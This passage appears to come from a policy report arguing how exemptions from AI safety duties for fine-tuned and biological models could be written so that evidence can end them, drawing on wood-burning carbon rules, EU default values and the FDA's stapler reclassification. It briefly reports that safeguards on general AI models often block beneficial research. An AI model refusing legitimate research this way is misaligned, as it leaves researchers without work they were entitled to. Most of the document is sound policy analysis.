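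A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist model that generates protein shapes. The table adds three computer benchmarks from the two news reports.

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Small proteins that bound their targets in a laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialist help) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
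| Designing a protein around a given structural feature | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a whole shape from a sequence, on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.38 (best internal model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The comparison is rough because the two laboratory experiments used partly different targets, and newer specialist models may do better than RFdiffusion, which dates from 2023. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models may have memorised some of the benchmark answers, since the structures were public. Even so, a general model now beats well-known specialist models at some tasks, though it falls far behind at others. Whether a model is general or specialist no longer reliably indicates whether it can design proteins.

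It matters even less when a general model operates the specialist tools. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude models choose, install and run openly available design tools. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one successful design.

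General models can also rebuild biological AI tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI's June 2026 model excelled at reproducing published tools of this kind and at running protein-design workflows. If a model can recreate a tool from its published description, withdrawing the original download gives less protection than it used to.

Lawmakers could use this to defend the current division. GPT-6 meets the EU's definition, and a thorough assessment of its systemic risk would include what it can do with specialist software. OpenAI already does something similar for a model aimed at biologists. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers biological risk evaluations and trust-based access.

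But the assessment covers only people who use the tool through that company's model. A trained biologist can run a specialist tool directly, and someone else can connect it to an open-weight language model whose developer has no duty to test for biological risk. The law may leave both cases out entirely, although a regulator would want to know if the same tool were attached to GPT-6.

### The case for controls elsewhere

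A sequence on a screen is harmless until someone turns it into a biological agent, which takes materials, equipment and practical skill that a DNA model does not supply. OpenAI's experiment illustrates the difficulty. Specialist software selected the 322 designs and a professional laboratory made them, but 287 showed no binding. Binding is also an early step, and OpenAI has not yet tested whether the proteins do anything useful after they bind.

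This argument is strong for amateurs. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly concludes that existing tests are not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It attributes this largely to the tests' limits, and still considers Anthropic's stricter precautions largely justified. The argument is weaker for a well-equipped group with laboratory skills, for which design may be the hardest part.

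The benefits are also large. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) expects design tools to speed up drug and vaccine work that used to take years of experiments. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, notes in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that many biological tools are defensive or analytic, and concentrates on those that contribute to design and engineering. Requiring a licence for every model trained on DNA would mostly burden university groups whose work poses little hazard.

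*AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a review by NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, drew on interviews suggesting that safeguards on general AI models often block beneficial research. A safety rule achieves little if it makes vaccine researchers switch to an unrestricted model.

Controlling DNA synthesis avoids some of these problems. Researchers commonly order DNA from companies, which can check the sequence against known hazards and verify the customer. The check works the same way whether the sequence came from Evo 2, GPT-6 or a textbook, so nobody has to decide what counts as a biological model. Screening fails if a customer can find a supplier that doesn't do it, and hazardous designs are harder to recognise when they are unfamiliar.

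Developers can also control how people use a tool. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a method NTI created for screening requests to protein-design tools. Its *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* recommends managed access, with tighter checks on users as a tool's risk rises. Both approaches work best when a tool runs on its developer's servers, but only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's survey are available solely through a hosted interface.

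Many scientists would resist restricting access to the rest of the biological models. Rosetta Commons (2025), a network of laboratories that develop protein-design software, told the US standards agency NIST that sharing code, weights and data has sped up their work and opened it to researchers without computing expertise. That is a good reason not to restrict access to low-risk tools.

Controls on DNA orders or access to the models would still depend on knowing what the models can do. A DNA supplier needs to know which kinds of unfamiliar sequence to look for, and a developer needs a basis for deciding who may use a tool. In Epoch AI's survey, only about nine of the 1,174 models other than the leading language models came with a test of whether they could perform a dangerous task.

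## Writing an exemption that evidence can end

Developers of exempt AI models rarely have to test them, so the evidence that could end an exemption seldom exists. A better-written exemption would require someone to produce that evidence. The wood case offers some guidance, but wood burning and AI differ in ways that affect the exemption's design.

### What carries over from wood

In both fields, officials took a convention made for one purpose and used it for another. The IPCC left wood's CO2 out of energy totals to avoid double counting, and the EU then counted those emissions as zero in its carbon pricing. Searchinger found that draft EU methods for certifying carbon removals also assumed biomass was carbon neutral. In AI, researchers used training compute to predict how well a model would perform, and lawmakers now use it to decide whose models need safety tests. *The Role of Compute Thresholds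 for AI Governance*, a law journal article, calls compute an imprecise indicator of harm and recommends using it as a filter for closer scrutiny.

Those who use an exemption don't have to prove the premise behind it. A power station doesn't have to show that the forest's loss affects anyone's target, and a company that fine-tunes a model doesn't have to show that the original developer assessed the risk.

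People and businesses also come to depend on an exemption. Bioenergy supplies almost 60% of the EU's renewable energy, more than wind and solar combined, according to the investor network PRI. A government that started charging for all of wood's CO2 would raise heating bills and upset investors who relied on the old rule. The AI exemptions are only a few years old, so lawmakers could probably add conditions more easily now than after another decade of investment.

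### Where the comparison fails

Carbon is measured in tonnes and is conserved. The carbon in a felled tree must end up in the air, in a product or in the ground, so an auditor can compare two accounts and look for missing tonnes. AI risk has no agreed unit, and risks can't just be added together. A protein-design tool and a language model that can operate it may pose more risk together than the sum of their separate risks. So an auditor can't confirm that a risk missing from one account appears in another.

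The operator of a wood-fired plant already knows roughly how much CO2 leaves the chimney, and the rules multiply that amount by zero, so ending the exemption would mean changing the zero. A regulator who ended an exemption for AI models would still have to find out which models were dangerous, using tests that cost money and are sometimes wrong.

Burning wood always emits CO2, even if regrowth later absorbs it. But fine-tuning a model on a shop's returns policy may add no risk, so counting their added risk as zero may be correct for many exempt models.

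Averages also matter less for AI than for wood. The climate responds to total CO2, so an emission factor that is right on average gives the right total even if it is wrong for every load of wood. Accounting for wood therefore needs better factors. With AI, most of the harm could come from one model in a thousand, and the average for the category wouldn't help anyone find it, so AI rules need a way to find the exceptions.

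A critic could fairly conclude that the comparison is misleading. It encourages readers to suspect a hidden harm behind every AI exemption, although the emissions from wood are known and the harm from most exempt models is conjecture. Wood is also a single case, and its premise often fails. The IPCC's default for annual crops would have been a more reassuring example. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of a more common comparison, reports similar complaints about relying on a single precedent and a biased historical record. It also finds that such comparisons can provide cautionary lessons even when the two fields are not alike. The wood case can illustrate how an unchecked premise survives for decades without being evidence that any premise about AI is false.

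Several authors have compared climate policy with AI policy, but none appears to discuss biomass. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* focuses on catastrophic risk, local benefits and jobs, and Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast* (2025) warns about loopholes in climate policy only in general terms. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes allowances, like those for pollution, for the computing that companies use to run models.

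*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) offers the closest comparison, proposing that developers hold tradable permits for training compute. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier, so a developer with good safeguards would need fewer permits for the same training run. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" but argues that regulators can verify compute much as they measure carbon at the smokestack. Wood burning shows the limit of that argument, because measuring emissions accurately achieves little if the rules then multiply them by zero. A category exemption in Christoph's system would likewise set the risk multiplier to zero without an evaluator's assessment.

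### Default values that a producer can replace

The Renewable Energy Directive already contains a better kind of rule. Under its Article 31, *Calculation of the greenhouse gas impact of biofuels, bioliquids and biomass fuels*, a producer can use a default value for a fuel's greenhouse gas saving or calculate an actual one. When the Commission adds or changes a default, it must normally choose a conservative value, one less favourable than normal production would justify. It uses a typical value if a factor contributes little to total emissions, varies little or would be expensive to measure.

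The European Union's default emissions for woodchips made from forest residues are about a fifth higher than the typical ones at every transport distance, which gives suppliers a reason to measure. For electricity from chips transported 2,500 to 10,000 km, the EU lists a typical emissions saving of 73% and a default of 67%. A plant that needs a saving of 70% fails with the default, but it can pass if its supplier documents typical emissions.

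The directive doesn't offer this choice for the CO2 from burning. If it did, a conservative default would be well above zero. The Commission might argue that the forest's response is too expensive to measure and choose a typical value instead, but that value wouldn't be zero for wood from live trees either.

The EU's border charge on carbon-intensive imports goes further by making defaults steadily less attractive. The law firm O'Melveny puts the mark-up on default values at 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. A default of 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel would rise to 2.6 tonnes from 2028. According to Eurometal's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*, the Commission phased in the mark-up partly because there might be too few verifiers at first.

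The economists Cicala, Hémous and Olsen study a stronger version in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*. Each firm chooses between a tax on its own verified emissions and a tax based on the average for firms that don't disclose. Suppose five plants emit 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 tonnes per unit of output. The average is 3, so the two cleanest plants disclose to pay less tax. That raises the average for the others to 4, so the plant that emits 3 discloses too. The average then rises to 4.5 and the plant that emits 4 discloses, leaving only the dirtiest plant that doesn't.

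An AI law could similarly presume that a model trained on data from human viruses needs restricted access, and lift the restriction once tests showed that the model couldn't perform certain dangerous tasks. Developers would have a reason to produce the evidence. But fuel producers can replace a default because they can measure their gas use and transport distances, and verifiers can check the results. Without accepted tests for AI models, a strict default would amount to a ban, and university groups would find it hardest to overturn. Companies would also lobby over the defaults. FuelsEurope (2026), which represents fuel producers, sent detailed recommendations in January on the draft revision of the directive's calculation rules.

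### Presumptions, registers and named parties

A rebuttable presumption can also favour the exempt company. The law presumes that a category is low-risk, and duties begin only when somebody produces evidence against a particular model. Developers of harmless models have no compliance costs, but somebody else has to find the evidence. The European Commission's power to designate general-purpose AI models works roughly this way. If lawmakers extended it to any model that failed a recognised safety test, they would close the gap for biological models without burdening the rest.

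Such an exemption could last simply because nobody looks for the evidence that would end it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that calls for more evidence also served to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. It argues that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks.

Requiring exempt systems only to register is an easy first step, and the EU debated such a rule in its 2026 Omnibus. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system in a sensitive field such as recruitment can avoid the high-risk duties if its provider judges that it poses no significant risk. The provider must document that assessment and register the system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration. It called the requirement a "disproportionate compliance burden" on the grounds that the systems posed no significant risk (draft quoted in Fernández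 Hernández, *Modificacion del RIA*, 2025). That reasoning is circular, since authorities need the register to check whether providers have judged the risk correctly. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), simplifies the entry but keeps the duty to register, and under its recitals authorities should be able to ask for the assessment.

Fine-tuned models have no such register. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) proposes that developers report each derivative's environmental impact in its metadata, the descriptive information published with a model, and that public dashboards show the totals. Developers could also use the metadata to name the original model, any teacher model and the main subjects of the training data, which might take ten minutes. People with bad intentions would leave the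 entry blank or lie, though. A register of thousands of models is also useful only if officials use it to choose which ones to test.

Lawmakers could also make an exemption depend on a named party. Someone who modifies a model would be exempt if they could name an original developer whose assessment covered that kind of modification, so one assessment could serve thousands of fine-tunes. This suits closed models better than open ones, whose developers can't control modifications. A university that trains a DNA model from scratch has no original developer to name, so the law would have to name the university, its funder or the website that hosts the model.

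### How the surgical stapler exemption ended

Medical device law shows how evidence can end an exemption, and how long that can take. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by the controls they need. In 1988 it put surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, in the lowest class, partly because surgeons had used them for years. A year later it exempted manufacturers from submitting new staplers for review before selling them.

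In April 2019 the FDA proposed ending the exemption for staplers used inside the body. *Statement from Jeffrey Shuren, M.D., J.D.*, by the director of the agency's device centre, cites as the reason more than 41,000 reports of problems with staplers and staples received from January 2011 to March 2018, including over 9,000 serious injuries and 366 deaths. An expert panel unanimously supported the change. In October 2021 the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* ended the exemption, 32 years after the agency had granted it.

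For years the public could see only about half of the evidence on surgical staplers. Becker's Hospital Review's *56K surgical stapler malfunctions were hidden from public* reports more than 110,000 malfunctions or injuries from 2011 to 2018, including more than 56,000 malfunctions recorded only in an internal FDA database. According to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*, the agency accepted nearly 10,000 reports into that database in 2016 alone.

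These counts are not failure rates, and a report doesn't prove that the stapler caused the injury. Some commenters on the proposal pointed out that surgeons use staplers in a very large number of operations, and the FDA agreed that it had to weigh the benefits. Because this exemption is one that failed, it can't show how often low-risk exemptions work well.

Several features of the procedure would still suit AI rules. The exemption removed the review before sale but not the requirement to report injuries, so evidence kept arriving. The FDA can reclassify a device based on "new information", including a new analysis of old data, and outsiders can petition it to do so. It could also end the exemption for only part of the category. RAPS's *FDA proposes reclassifying surgical staplers* explains that staplers for external use would stay exempt because the available information gave no reason to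 change their status.

The FDA must base a reclassification on publicly available evidence. An AI regulator would find that harder for biological models because some findings need to stay secret, so it might need a confidential panel to review them. It also couldn't wait for thousands of injury reports if a single failure might cause a catastrophe.

### Review dates

The EU's border-charge defaults must be revised by December 2027, according to the text on the Norwegian site Europalov. Compute thresholds need more frequent reviews because algorithms improve quickly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that training models to reason gives large gains for relatively little compute, which makes total training compute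 a worse guide to ability.

Officials can treat a review as a formality and renew the exemption. Under a sunset clause, the exemption lapses unless the regulator publishes evidence for keeping it. This rightly puts the burden of proof on keeping the exemption, but companies would find it harder to plan, and if an understaffed regulator missed the deadline, thousands of harmless developers could face the full duties. A milder clause would require only registration and random testing after the exemption lapsed.

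### When testing a sample beats exempting the class

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds as the best tool for keeping the burden of regulation low. Models below a threshold could still face a short screening test. A model that passed would stay exempt, and one that failed would get a full assessment. For fine-tuned models, the test could be an automated set of questions, like those in the behaviour-based comparisons. For biological models, specialists would have to choose the tasks and judge the results.

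Screening a whole class is worthwhile if

p × (1 − m) × (B − F) > c + (1 − p) × f × F

p is the share of models that are dangerous, m is the share of dangerous models that the screen misses, and f is the share of harmless models that it flags. The screen costs c, a full assessment costs F, and B is the value of the harm avoided by catching one dangerous model. The table uses assumed numbers, though 600 biological models a year roughly matches Epoch AI's survey.

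| | Fine-tuned models | Biological models |
|---|---|---|
| Models released in a year | 20,000 | 600 |
| Cost of one screening test (c) | $500 | $5,000 |
| Dangerous models missed (m) | 20% | 20% |
| False alarms among harmless models (f) | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of a full assessment (F) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Harm avoided per dangerous model caught (B) | $2 million | $2 million |
| Dangerous share above which screening all of them pays | 0.19% | 0.48% |

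Suppose 12 of the 600 biological models, or 2%, are dangerous. Screening all 600 costs $3 million, and fully assessing the roughly 39 that fail costs about $2 million more. The screen catches nine or ten of the 12 dangerous models, for a net benefit of about $14 million. Testing a random tenth of the models would bring only a tenth of that benefit, so the regulator should screen the whole class.

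The regulator doesn't know what share of fine-tuned models is dangerous. Suppose it is either 0.01% (2 models) or 0.5% (100 models), and the regulator sees a 20% chance of the higher figure. The regulator could screen 1,000 models at random, then screen the other 19,000 only if full assessments confirmed that at least two of the first 1,000 were dangerous. The next table compares the policies by expected net benefit.

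| Policy for fine-tuned models | If 2 are dangerous | If 100 are dangerous | Weighted by the chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen all 20,000 | −$57 million | +$96 million | −$26 million |
| Screen 1,000, then decide | −$3 million | +$88 million | +$15 million |

Screening every model is worse than exempting them all, because the regulator would probably spend $60 million to catch one or two models. Sampling does better than either policy because the regulator can learn which situation it is in for about $3 million. With these numbers, sampling beats exempting the class if the chance of the higher share is more than about 3%. If that chance is above about 87%, the regulator should skip the sample and screen every model.

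False alarms account for most of the cost of screening. If better tests cut them from 5% to 1%, screening all the fine-tuned models would be worth the cost once 0.06% of them were dangerous, rather than 0.19%. Halving the price of the test instead would lower that threshold only to 0.18%. The value of the harm avoided is the most debatable number. If it were $20 million per dangerous model instead of $2 million, the threshold would be about 0.02%.

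A clean sample wouldn't prove the class was safe. If the regulator screened 1,000 models and found no dangerous ones, the true share could still be as high as 0.37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a share above 0.19% would require a clean sample of about 2,000 models and cost around $6 million.

Random testing is also a poor way to catch one very dangerous model. If only two of the 20,000 were dangerous, a sample of 1,000 would miss both 92% of the time. The regulator should also test the most downloaded models and those trained on dangerous subjects, and keep these results separate so that they don't distort the estimate for the class. It should keep the questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to pass.

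The regulator can run the screen on open-weight models without the developer's help, but it would need a legal right of access to closed models. It could also pay for the tests itself. Testing the sample of 1,000 would cost about $150 per model, averaged over all 20,000 fine-tuned models.
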